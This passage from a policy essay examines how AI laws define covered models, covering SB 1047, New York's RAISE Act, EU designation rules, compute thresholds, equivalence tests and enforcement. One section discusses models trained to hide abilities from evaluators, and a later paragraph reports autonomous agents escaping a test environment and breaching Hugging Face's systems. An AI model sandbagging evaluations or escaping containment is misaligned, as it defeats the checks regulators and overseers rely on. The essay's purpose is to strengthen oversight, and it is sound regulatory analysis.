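The terms of such deals also change quickly. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024 and its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing capacity in October 2025. A regulator relying on a 2023 assessment of the partnership would have been using outdated terms.

Licence-and-hire deals can change who has power very quickly. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a laboratory that made chatbots, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. That September the British authority decided that the deal counted as a merger, but allowed it. This is the opposite of the FTC position that Nvidia and Groq relied on.

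Under an AI statute that puts duties on whoever trained the model, such a deal could leave those duties with a company that has no engineers, while the buyer runs and improves the model. The power-and-economics test would attribute the model to the buyer if the buyer now made the decisions about it and received the income. If the old laboratory kept selling its own copy, it would have to keep its duties for that copy. A statute should state this explicitly, because a test for one controlling company doesn't fit two companies that separately control copies of the same weights.

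### SB 1047 and corporate formalities

California's legislature passed a clause on corporate structure in the bill that preceded SB 53, but Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024. The State Assembly's analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor".

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) told courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and make affiliated companies jointly and severally liable, meaning that the state could collect the full amount from any of them. A court had to do this, as far as other law allowed, if it reached two conclusions:

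1. When the affiliated companies developed their corporate structure, they "took steps to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability".
2. As a result of those steps, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or injunctive relief under the bill's enforcement section.

Suppose a group trains a model with $150 million of computing through a subsidiary that holds only $2 million. For a first violation that caused serious harm, the bill allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the computing cost, or $15 million, which would leave the subsidiary $13 million short. If the group had kept the subsidiary poor to avoid liability, and had no reasonable excuse, the court would have had to let the state collect from the parent. If the subsidiary had lost its money in business, the first condition would not have been met, and the parent would have owed nothing under this clause.

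The clause dealt with who pays after a violation, so it wouldn't have brought any model over the compute threshold. It also applied only to "affiliated entities", which the bill didn't define, and a cloud company with a contract but no shares could have argued that it wasn't one. The bill's definition of a "person", and therefore of a developer, might have helped more with thresholds because it included a "group of persons acting in concert". The state could have argued that two sister companies that trained models separately and planned to merge them were a single developer. SB 53 has no corporate-formalities clause.

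### Would passive investors be liable?

Investors object that a test like this would make them responsible for models they didn't help make, and FIN 46 offers some evidence for their concern. CFO reported on the energy company Sempra, whose San Diego utility had to buy electricity from small local producers under a 1978 federal law. Under a FASB staff interpretation, buying a large enough share of a plant's lifetime output could raise the question of whether to consolidate the plant. Slides from the IFRS Foundation list the coverage of some suppliers and customers among the revised rule's surprises.

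A FASB project manager conceded that the rule may have caught some innocent companies but cited Enron as a reason to accept that risk, according to GlobalCapital's *FASB Admits Consolidation Catches Some Innocent Victims*. American Banker's *Technical Summary of FIN 46* notes that such companies might be unable to comply because many older contracts gave them no right to demand the figures they needed for the calculation, so FASB created an exception.

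These problems came from a rule based mainly on losses and gains, and the power element removes most of them. A pension fund that puts $200 million into a laboratory may lose it all, but if it has no say over training or release, the laboratory's models aren't attributed to it. A company that does have a say can usually get the information it needs to comply.

A test based on power can also cover people who only make decisions on behalf of others. PwC (2014) says that FAS 167 would have made many asset managers consolidate the funds they ran for clients. Few people thought such accounts would be useful, and FASB let those managers keep using the older test. An AI clause could exempt a contractor that runs training for a laboratory at an ordinary fee, much as IFRS 10 exempts agents from consolidation.

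Investors' veto rights are harder to deal with. Large investors usually want the right to block a sale of the company or an issue of new shares, and accountants don't treat such protective rights as power. But an investor might also have the right to stop the release of a model that failed its safety tests. If that right counted as power, a cautious investor would give it up to avoid liability, and the laboratory would lose a useful check. The statute should therefore not treat a veto as power if the investor can use it only on safety grounds, unless the investor has used it for something else, such as delaying a model that would compete with its own.

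## Covering models that match a regulated model's capability

Purpose tests, aggregation rules and attribution rules all depend on finding something artificial, such as a divided training run or a company with no real business. A developer that distils a strong model into a cheap one because customers want it has done nothing artificial, but the result may be just as dangerous. An equivalence clause covers the cheap model because of what it can do, whatever the developer's motive or method. California and New York each drafted such a clause and later dropped it, but the EU's AI Act has a version in force.

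### "Similar or greater performance" in California

SB 1047, the vetoed bill that preceded California's current law, once defined a covered model as one that met either of two tests. The first was training with more than 10^26 operations. The second was training with enough compute that the model could reasonably be expected to match or outperform a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, as measured by benchmarks commonly used for leading models. The June 2024 version of the bill, California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), shows the second test struck out.

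The words "in 2024" tied the standard to that year's training methods. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed in April to delete them from the first route, where an earlier draft had left them by mistake. They stayed in the second route, so as methods improved, models trained with less and less compute would have met the standard.

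The clause had two drafting faults that a successor should avoid. One was that it depended on the performance one could expect from a given amount of compute, because the bill's duties began before training, when there was nothing to measure. An equivalence clause needs to cover a developer with a secret and unusually efficient method, but that developer could have argued that nobody would expect that performance from so little compute.

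The other fault was that the reference model didn't exist. Pistillo and Villalobos noted at the end of 2024 that no known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer would have had to compare a model it hadn't trained with a hypothetical one.

In May 2024 the software trade association SIIA (2024) and nine other business groups complained that the clause gave "little to no certainty" and that its thresholds would be obsolete within a year. They also argued that it would burden capable but responsible models while missing small, malicious ones. The complaint about certainty was fair. The argument about small, malicious models supports testing for dangerous abilities directly, and does not support a threshold based on compute alone.

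Wiener was more concerned about small companies. Transformer quoted him as saying, "We're not looking to cover startups." In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024), he said he was considering changes to the definition so that startups and academics would know they faced no new duties. The June amendment followed about two weeks later. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that the amendment responded to fears that the clause would gradually cover smaller models. It deleted the equivalence route and added a second condition to the compute route, requiring the computing to cost more than $100 million at market prices.

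The blogger thezvi objected in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that a law that had grown stricter over time would now grow weaker. If computing prices fall 30% a year and the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the $100 million that buys 10^26 operations in 2024 buys about 2 × 10^26 in 2026, enough to train a model that would have taken 1.8 × 10^27 in 2024. A developer could then build a model well beyond the original standard and still be exempt.

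thezvi also thought that the old bill had already dealt with harmless models through its "limited duty exemption". A developer could claim the exemption by certifying that its model was no more capable than one that clearly lacked hazardous abilities, or than another exempt model. As the list of exempt models grew, later developers could rely on it. But the developer had to sign the certificate under penalty of perjury, and SIIA argued that nobody could be certain enough to do so. The Assembly's privacy committee later removed the exemption as well.

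Governor Newsom vetoed the bill even though the equivalence clause had been deleted. In his veto message, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, he said a key question was whether to regulate by the cost and number of computations or by a system's actual risks. The deleted clause was the part of the definition closest to regulating by risk, though it measured general performance instead.

### Why "derivatives" didn't replace it

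The final text, which the California Legislature passed in August 2024, extended some duties to "covered model derivatives", which were copies of a covered model, including copies modified, fine-tuned up to a limit or combined with other software. A distilled model has its own weights, so it isn't a copy. The bill also required developers to consider whether someone could use their model to create "another covered model" that might cause serious harm. A student model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations wouldn't have been a covered model, so it fell outside that duty too.

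The fine-tuning limit determined who was responsible for a modified model. Under the June version, a company became responsible if it fine-tuned someone else's model with more than 25% of the original training compute. The final version replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. For an original model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, responsibility would have passed at 1.25 × 10^26 under the June version and at 3 × 10^25 under the final one.

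Neither threshold has much to do with danger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) cites leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. It compares them with OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples begins to change a model's behaviour. The committee estimated those examples at roughly 200,000 tokens, or 65 million times less data. A fine-tuner could therefore make a safe model unsafe long before reaching either threshold.

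The final wording also had an odd gap, because a copy counted as a fine-tuned derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy fine-tuned for $50,000. A court might have called that copy a covered model anyway, since its weights still depended on the original training, but the drafters shouldn't have left the question open.

Lawmakers gave the state a way to update the compute figures. The Assembly committee had pointed out that a fixed threshold can be wrong, since a model trained with 10^25 operations might become dangerous and one trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. A new Frontier Model Division was to revise the figures from 2027. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that Wiener then removed the division because stakeholders feared too much bureaucracy, and the final bill gave the job to an existing agency,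 subject to a board's approval. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the $100 million condition would have remained, so a distilled model that cost $20 million would still have been outside the law.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature tried a narrower approach in the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Governor Hochul signed that December. The act defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also counted a model distilled from one of these as a frontier model if the distilled model's own computing cost more than $5 million.

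The act defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The clause therefore did not cover an efficient model that matched a larger one's capabilities but was developed independently. This made it much less threatening to ordinary research than California's clause, and a regulator could often prove from training records that a larger model had been used.

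It left several ways out:

- A student as large as its teacher wasn't "smaller".
- A developer that used the teacher only to score answers during reinforcement learning could argue that this wasn't supervised learning.
- The clause covered students of models that met the main definition, so a student of a student was arguably free.
- Computing cost meant the cost of the final training run, which left out the cost of having the teacher generate the data.
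- No provision explained how to measure "similar".

If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the $5 million minimum corresponds to 5 × 10^24 operations. A developer could stay below that minimum if distillation saved enough compute.

The clause posed little threat to startups because the act's duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A startup that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would have made a frontier model but owed no duties. A laboratory that had already spent $300 million training a teacher model would have owed duties for both the teacher and the student model.

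The March 2026 amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the whole article and left only the compute threshold. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul gave only a general explanation, complaining of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition as almost a copy of California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that matching laws may make it easier to comply in several states. The desire for uniform laws explains the deletion without assuming that legislators judged distilled models to be safe. Hochul's complaint about specificity could also fairly apply to the phrase "similar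 or equivalent capabilities".

Large laboratories must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model or substantially modified version of one. Because of the deletion, a distilled model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations needs no report, even if it is a laboratory's best-selling product, unless it counts as a modified version of its teacher.

New York could restore some coverage more easily than California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California relies on recommendations to its legislature for new definitions, whereas New York's regulator can make rules. But a rule restoring a category the legislature had just deleted would invite a lawsuit. It would be safer for the regulator to use the annual report it must publish from 2028 to recommend a change.

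### How a fixed reference model drifts

California's drafters tied equivalence to the abilities of a 2024 model, and the compute needed to match those abilities keeps falling. If it falls threefold a year, a developer needs 10^26 ÷ 3^*t* operations after *t* years, or about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years.

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Their plausible range was five to fourteen months. The table shows how much this range matters. Its last column assumes that 10^26 operations cost $100 million and that computing prices stay the same.

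| Year | Halving every 14 months | Threefold a year | Halving every 5 months | Cost at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | $100 million |
| 2026 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 | $11 million |
| 2028 | 9.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 | $1.2 million |
| 2030 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 | $140,000 |

The critics who feared for small developers were right that the clause would reach smaller projects over time. If the cost of matching a regulated model's capability falls threefold a year, a clause written for a few large laboratories would cover a $1.2 million project within four years. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the cost would fall to $9.3 million by 2028.

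A legislature could instead use a moving reference, such as a model trained with 10^26 operations by the ordinary methods of the current year. In 2026, the clause would then not cover a model that only matched the 2024 reference, because ordinary methods can produce such a model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations. It would cover only models trained far more efficiently than their contemporaries, typically because their developers had distilled stronger models.

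The choice between a moving and a fixed reference depends on why the legislature wants the clause. A moving reference keeps unusually efficient models from escaping the compute threshold. If the aim is to protect the public from a certain level of capability, a fixed reference fits better. A model that can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen in 2024 can still do so in 2028, but under a moving reference the law would stop covering it once the leading models had advanced far enough.

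### Designation in the EU

The AI Act's standard for systemic risk changes as the most advanced models improve. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Exceeding the training compute threshold of 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model has them. Under the Act's text, a provider whose model matches the best with 8 × 10^24 operations has a systemic-risk model and should notify the Commission, although the provider could easily claim that it hadn't realised this.

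The Commission can also designate a model itself, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is
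- its reach among businesses, which the act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

The Commission may weigh impact as well as capability, so it could designate a distilled model with 12,000 business customers even if its benchmark results were slightly below the best. This flexibility makes it hard to design a model to avoid designation, but it also means providers can't know in advance whether the Commission will act.

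Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition or learning that it will. With the notice, it may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally doesn't pose systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

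A reference point that moves with the most advanced models helps providers. A provider whose model took 2 × 10^25 operations to train in 2024 could argue in 2028 that the model is far behind the most advanced ones. Without such arguments, the presumption's fixed threshold would cover more and more ordinary models. About twenty models had crossed it by the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos.

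The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also use compute to cover modified models. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. If the original model poses systemic risk and the company can't find or estimate its training compute, the company uses a third of the 10^25 systemic-risk threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24. The guidelines give companies a number to plan around, but the California committee's objection applies here too, because modifications that use little compute can remove safeguards. To deal with those, the Commission would have to use its designation power or rely on the original provider's duties.

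The Commission has been able to fine model providers only since August 2026, so courts have had almost no time to decide how much evidence a contested designation needs. Designation still has a clear advantage over an automatic equivalence clause because it applies to a named model from the date of designation, so a provider doesn't discover years later that it had been breaking the law.

### What drug law says about "substantially similar"

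American drug law has used an equivalence clause since 1986. Chemists had been making small chemical changes to illegal drugs and selling the results legally until the government listed them. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act treats an unlisted substance meant for human consumption as a listed one if it is an "analogue". Most courts count a substance as an analogue only if its chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a seriously restricted drug and it has, or the seller claims it has, a similar or stronger effect on the nervous system.

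The statute doesn't define "substantially similar", and experts can disagree about what it means. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado threw out charges over a drug called AET because chemists couldn't agree even on how to compare its structure with a listed drug's. The judge held that the law was too vague to apply to AET. Other courts have generally upheld the law.

The Supreme Court took up a related problem in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts" to a video store in Virginia, labelled them as not for human consumption and compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. The trial judge told jurors they needn't find that he knew the products were illegal or knew what made them analogues. The Supreme Court rejected that instruction and held that prosecutors must prove either that a defendant knew the substance was controlled, even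 if he didn't know which substance it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he didn't know the law. McFadden had argued that the act would otherwise be unconstitutionally vague. The court replied that the knowledge requirement reduces that concern, and it left "substantially similar" undefined.

The first lesson for AI is to require two conditions, with origin in place of chemical structure and performance in place of effect. Such a clause, like New York's, covers a model only if its developer derived it from a covered model *and* it performs similarly. This exempts independent research, but it also misses an equally dangerous model built from scratch.

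*McFadden* also suggests what a developer should have to know before it can be fined. A developer that had seen test results matching the reference model, and knew it had used that model's outputs for training, would know the relevant features. It couldn't avoid a fine by saying it had never read the statute. A developer that had honestly tested its model and got a lower score would owe no fine, though it might have to comply once the regulator showed the score was wrong. American courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses than in criminal law, so a clause that only imposed duties from that point on would be easier to defend than the drug statute.

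Unlike a chemist, who can examine a molecule before selling it, a developer can't measure a model's capability before training it. Duties triggered by matching a regulated model's capability should therefore begin after testing and before release. Under the June version of SB 1047, a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model until it met the ordinary duties. A new clause could treat wrong forecasts of capability the same way.

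### Choosing the tests and the margin

California's clause compared general performance, which is a poor test for laws about catastrophic harm. A model may equal the reference model at summarising documents and answering exam questions but be much worse at planning a cyberattack. New York's current law lists the relevant harms: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, serious crimes and cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, and escape from control. An equivalence test should measure the abilities that make those harms possible.

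The reference should be a real model whose weights the regulator can order preserved for retesting. Published scores aren't enough, because results change with the instructions, tools and amount of inference compute a model gets. Both models should be tested with the same tools and budget per task. The candidate should also be tested at the most powerful setting its customers can buy, so that a developer can't submit results from the cheapest setting instead.

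A rule that covers models with "similar" capability needs a numerical margin. Suppose the regulator treats a model as equivalent if it scores no more than five percentage points below the reference model. The reference solves 70% of 400 tasks and the candidate solves 68%. With separate samples of that size, the two-point gap is uncertain by about 6.4 points either way, so the candidate's true score could be anywhere from 8.4 points below the reference to 4.4 points above it. Because that range extends past the five-point margin, the regulator hasn't proved equivalence. With 4,000 tasks, the range narrows to roughly zero to four points below, which is within the margin and proves equivalence.

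The statute must say who bears the uncertainty in test scores. If it covered every model that wasn't *significantly worse* than the reference, a small, careless test would bring more models under the statute than a thorough one. With 100 tasks, a candidate that scored 58% would still count as similar. The regulator should instead have to show that the gap in scores lies within the margin, which gives it a reason to test properly.

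If a match on any one ability is enough to regulate a model, adding tests increases the chance of a false match. When each test wrongly finds a match 5% of the time, three independent tests produce at least one false match in about 14% of cases, and ten do so in about 40%. But averaging all the tests would let a model that excels at biology escape regulation because it is bad at hacking. A sensible compromise is to judge each kind of harm separately and repeat any test that shows a match before acting on it.

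The developer can run the first round of tests, since it has the model and the hardware, but it shouldn't choose the tasks. The regulator should keep some tasks secret until testing begins and have an independent evaluator repeat any test with a result near the margin.

### Models that do worse when tested

A developer may train a model to hide an ability, or a model may refuse dangerous requests that it would answer after a few hours of fine-tuning. An equivalence clause that relied on ordinary test scores would miss both cases.

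The June version of SB 1047 counted a hazardous ability even if it would appear only after outside experts fine-tuned the model and made other changes to try to demonstrate it. SIIA objected that this covered models that third parties had, in effect, jailbroken by getting around their safeguards. The objection has some force, since experts with unlimited resources could teach almost any model something dangerous, which would create an ability rather than reveal one.

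A compute budget for evaluators would separate the two cases fairly well. The clause could let them use up to, say, 1% of the model's training compute, plus any tools that customers can connect to it. For a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, that is 9 × 10^23. Any ability they produce within these limits would count. If the developer removed dangerous material from the training data and the evaluators still can't produce the ability, the model is truly weaker in that respect and shouldn't count as equivalent. This would reward developers for lasting safety improvements.

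If a developer refuses access or deliberately trains its model to fail capability tests, the regulator should be able to presume that the model matches the regulated one. A low score alone shouldn't justify that presumption, because distilled models often do worse than their teachers on unfamiliar problems as an ordinary result of distillation.

### Efficiency, small firms and risk

The main argument against equivalence clauses is that they penalise developers for using less compute, even though using less saves money and electricity and lets smaller companies compete. If complying with a safety law costs $6 million a year, that is 6% of the cost of a $100 million training run but more than half the cost of an $11 million one. If training costs fall threefold each year, by 2028 a year of compliance would cost five times as much as training, and few small companies would build such a model.

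The reply is that a model's harm doesn't depend on its price. The Center for Data Innovation warns that a distilled model may inherit a frontier model's abilities without its safeguards, which would make it worse in one respect. That warning mainly concerns people who copy a model without permission, and an equivalence clause would do little to stop them. But a legitimate distiller also has to rebuild the safeguards, and a law that applies only above 10^26 training operations requires nobody to check whether it did.

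On principle, the reply seems to me stronger than the objection, but it doesn't show that every small developer should carry the full set of duties. SB 1047 made no allowance for a developer's revenue, whereas California and New York now keep their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The California State Assembly explained an earlier, lower revenue floor as a way to spare small startups. If either state added an equivalence clause to its present law, a small company with an equivalent model would mostly have to publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, which would cost far less than $6 million a year.

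It would also achieve less, because the small company would owe no safety framework and no published assessment of catastrophic risk, even if its model were as dangerous as a large laboratory's. A legislature that finds this unacceptable could also require developers to test every equivalent model for the most dangerous abilities before release, and impose the other heavier duties only on large developers.

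A harder objection is that once dozens of equally capable models are free to download, duties on one more developer barely reduce the risk. The clause should therefore let the regulator lift the duties for models at a given capability level when comparable models are widely available. But if the duties lapsed automatically, a single company could free all its competitors from them by publishing a dangerous model's weights. The regulator should instead have to decide, at a review every two years or so, whether another model at that level would still add to the danger, and should name a new reference model at the same time.

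## What enforcement demands of regulators and developers

To apply an equivalence clause, a regulator needs access to both the model and its reference. The other clauses depend on facts that are mostly in developers' files, and the authorities that would need those files are still being set up. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the office that will run it announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026. A drafter should therefore check what each clause requires the regulator to prove and whether the regulator can get the evidence.

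### What the regulator must prove

A purpose test requires evidence of intent. Regulators will rarely see the most obvious evidence, such as a lawyer's email explaining how to stay below 10^26 operations, because confidential legal advice is privileged. A developer usually waives that privilege only if it relies on the advice in its own defence. Budgets, board papers and chip reservations are normally not privileged, and managers write most of them before they expect a dispute. If two sister companies used one chip reservation for their supposedly separate runs, and signed it before either run began, that contract is better evidence of a plan than their managers' later recollections.

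An aggregation rule requires the regulator to prove less. When several training runs contribute to the same weights, the regulator has to show only which runs contributed and how many operations each took. Compute logs can record both, and the regulator can use the weights to confirm them. For example, if a parent company made its model by averaging two others, an examiner with all three sets of weights can repeat the calculation. For loosely connected runs, the logs can also show the dates, staff and chips that would support a presumption of a common plan.

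Attribution depends on who controls a laboratory's decisions. A cloud company's power to approve training runs may come from its main contract, a side letter, or the laboratory's unwritten practice of asking before each run. The regulator therefore needs the approval emails as well as the contracts. The FTC studied cloud partnerships using its authority to order companies to file special reports, which it can use without first suspecting a violation.

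A regulator needs test results to enforce an equivalence clause. If the clause covers only models derived from a covered model, the regulator must also prove the derivation, using the training data or records of who queried the covered model. Those records may belong to a competitor of the developer, so the regulator needs the power to demand evidence from third parties.

### What regulators can get now

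| Authority | Records it receives or can demand | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | $1 million per violation |
| New York's attorney general and AI oversight office | Much the same, plus ownership statements from large developers | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
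| EU AI Office | Technical documents that include training compute, further information on request, and access to the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both American states mainly receive documents from developers that already accept they are covered. A developer that considers itself below the threshold sends nothing. The states' attorneys general can subpoena documents under general state powers, but they first need a reason to investigate. Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence and letting government bodies verify it. This approach is little help when a company discloses nothing.

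The EU is better placed to enforce its rules because providers of general-purpose models must record their training compute, even when it is well below 10^25 operations, and give the record to the AI Office on request. The office can also demand further information, and can evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the record-keeping duty, so the office may have no compute records for them. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but they also handle tasks such as research funding and international cooperation.

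New York has far fewer staff. The first full-time hire at its AI oversight office, DIGIT, was deputy director Marc Gilman, who previously ran compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT, which is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, which was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

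The amended act, published by the New York State Senate, gives DIGIT no express power to audit a developer or demand its training logs. DIGIT can make rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could try to create a duty to file compute records. The act does require a privately held large developer to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. This disclosure would help prove affiliation through shares, but it wouldn't reveal a cloud company that controls a laboratory entirely by contract.

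New York's penalties may also be too small. If a large developer wrongly treats itself as uncovered and files nothing for a year, DIGIT can charge it $1,000 a day for the missing disclosure statement, or $365,000, plus the fees it should have paid towards the office's costs. That is far below the $6 million annual compliance cost in the earlier examples. The attorney general could seek up to $13 million if a court counted one missing safety framework and four missing quarterly summaries as five violations, but only up to $1 million if it counted them as a single continuing failure.

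StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in late October, that would require state-licensed examiners to assess developers' safety practices. It would also cover frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, even if they had little revenue, so the regulator could use their financial accounts to prove that heavier duties applied. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which supports the bill, told StateScoop that examiners would need proper access, and cited a July incident in which a group of autonomous AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. He said the outside researchers who investigated had limited information and only a few days.

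### How the IRS rationed a broad test

Even with good evidence, a regulator can't investigate every arrangement that a broad test might cover, and the companies it regulates will fear that it will try. The IRS dealt with both problems by requiring its staff to get permission before applying such a test. *Longstanding Questions on Economic Substance Penalties Resurface Amidst Rising Tide of Cases* (Hani and Tebbs, 2024) traces how those controls developed and then loosened.

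From September 2010, six months after Congress codified the economic substance doctrine, IRS examiners of large companies needed a senior executive's approval to propose the related penalty. From July 2011 they also needed it to raise the doctrine. An examiner first had to consider eighteen factors suggesting that the doctrine didn't fit, then answer seven questions, any of which could rule out using it. One was whether another rule, such as the step transaction doctrine, dealt with the problem better. If so, the examiner had to use that rule. The executive also had to consult the agency's lawyers before deciding.

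In April 2022 the IRS dropped the requirement for executive approval and nearly all the factors. An examiner now needs only an immediate supervisor's agreement to raise the doctrine, plus a lawyer's advice if the issue is new or significant, and may raise it alongside other rules.

Courts issued fewer than fifteen decisions on the codified economic substance doctrine between 2010 and June 2024, about one a year. The approval rules explain only part of this, because many cases in those years concerned transactions from before 2010. The count also excludes disputes that settled. The IRS seems to have used the doctrine more since 2022. Hani and Tebbs cite several prominent Tax Court cases in which it appeared. Hodes and Silva (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Codified Economic Substance* and add that staff cuts will mean fewer audits in the near future.

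An AI regulator could adopt the IRS's 2011 controls almost unchanged. Its staff would have to try aggregation and attribution first, and the head of the agency would have to approve any use of the purpose test in writing. The legislature should put that approval requirement in the statute, since the IRS removed its own controls with an internal memo. With controls this strict, though, a regulator overseeing a handful of developers might never produce a precedent, since the IRS's early rate was about one decision a year across the whole American economy. Published opinions from an advisory panel like Britain's would be a partial substitute.

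### Making developers disclose

American taxpayers must file a form describing certain "reportable" transactions, so the IRS doesn't rely on auditors to find every scheme. Some transactions are reportable because the IRS has named them as abusive. Others are reportable because of specific features, such as an adviser's promise to refund the fee if the tax benefit fails, or a company's claim of a loss of at least $10 million in one year. Advisers must also file a form and keep lists of their clients.

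Britain has required something similar since 2004. A promoter must tell HMRC about a tax scheme with certain features within five days of offering it to clients. HMRC gives the scheme a number, which clients put on their tax returns. A company that designs a scheme for its own use generally has thirty days to report it. This in-house duty is the closer model for AI, because frontier developers will mostly design their own training plans. A duty on advisers could still help, since one law firm may suggest the same structure to several laboratories.

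Disclosure works badly when the law doesn't specify what to disclose. The American penalty for transactions that lack economic substance rises from 20% to 40% unless the taxpayer discloses the "relevant facts", but no regulation defines them. The IRS applied the higher rate to Siemens's American subsidiary, which argued in a Tax Court petition that it had reported its transaction on an official form before the IRS contacted it. Courts applying an older penalty could be lenient. An appeals court held that one insurer had made adequate disclosure when it ticked a box calling itself a "stock" company and attached accounts that called it a "mutual" company. An AI developer with the same freedom could attach a thousand pages of logs and leave the regulator to find the merger in them.

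Companies also worry that disclosure invites an audit, as Hani and Tebbs note. Disclosing a doubtful transaction lowers the tax penalty but doesn't remove it, so a company that thinks detection is unlikely may prefer to say nothing. Canada gives companies a stronger incentive to disclose by removing the penalty if they do so on time.

The filing threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations suggested earlier should apply to the total that a developer and its affiliates use for training over twelve months. Otherwise a group could divide 1.4 × 10^26 operations into three runs of about 4.7 × 10^25 and file nothing. Some laboratories that train many small, unrelated models will also have to file. That would be a serious flaw if the rule imposed safety duties, but it's tolerable because the rule only requires a form.

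Before training, the developer would tell the regulator the planned compute, the starting checkpoint, any stronger model it would learn from, the companies involved and any plan to merge weights. Within thirty days of finishing, it would report the actual figures and explain large changes. Filing wouldn't be an admission that the model was covered. A full and timely filing would protect the developer from fines for the arrangement it described, though the regulator could still apply safety duties from then on.

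Two laboratories owned by the same parent might file in different states, so regulators would need to compare their forms. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing confidential safety reports through a platform that state financial regulators already have. Regulators could share training plans on the same platform if their states' confidentiality laws allowed it.

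### Rulings and safe harbours

A developer that has disclosed its plan will want to know whether the plan is lawful. The IRS answers many such questions through private rulings, which bind the agency if the taxpayer described the facts accurately. But in 2010 it announced that it wouldn't rule on whether the economic substance doctrine applied to a transaction or whether the transaction satisfied it. HMRC offers no formal clearance under Britain's general anti-abuse rule. Hodes and Silva note that the IRS has also never published the "angel list" of safe transactions that taxpayers have long requested.

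Tax authorities are reluctant to rule on plans in advance because companies could submit one variation after another until they found the exact limit. An AI regulator would face the same tactic, but from far fewer applicants. It could charge a fee, refuse hypothetical questions and require a named executive to sign the facts. A ruling should lapse if the developer changes the plan. The regulator would also learn from each request about methods of avoidance that it hadn't considered.

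Safe harbours can protect most companies without individual rulings. For example, if a company, its affiliates and its partners together used less than 5 × 10^25 operations in training over two years, adding up their runs couldn't bring any of their new models to 10^26. The statute could bar the regulator from challenging such companies for dividing training. This protection should exclude work on older checkpoints, because a developer could begin with a model that already took 9 × 10^25 operations. It also shouldn't prevent challenges under an equivalence clause.

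### What compute logs could show

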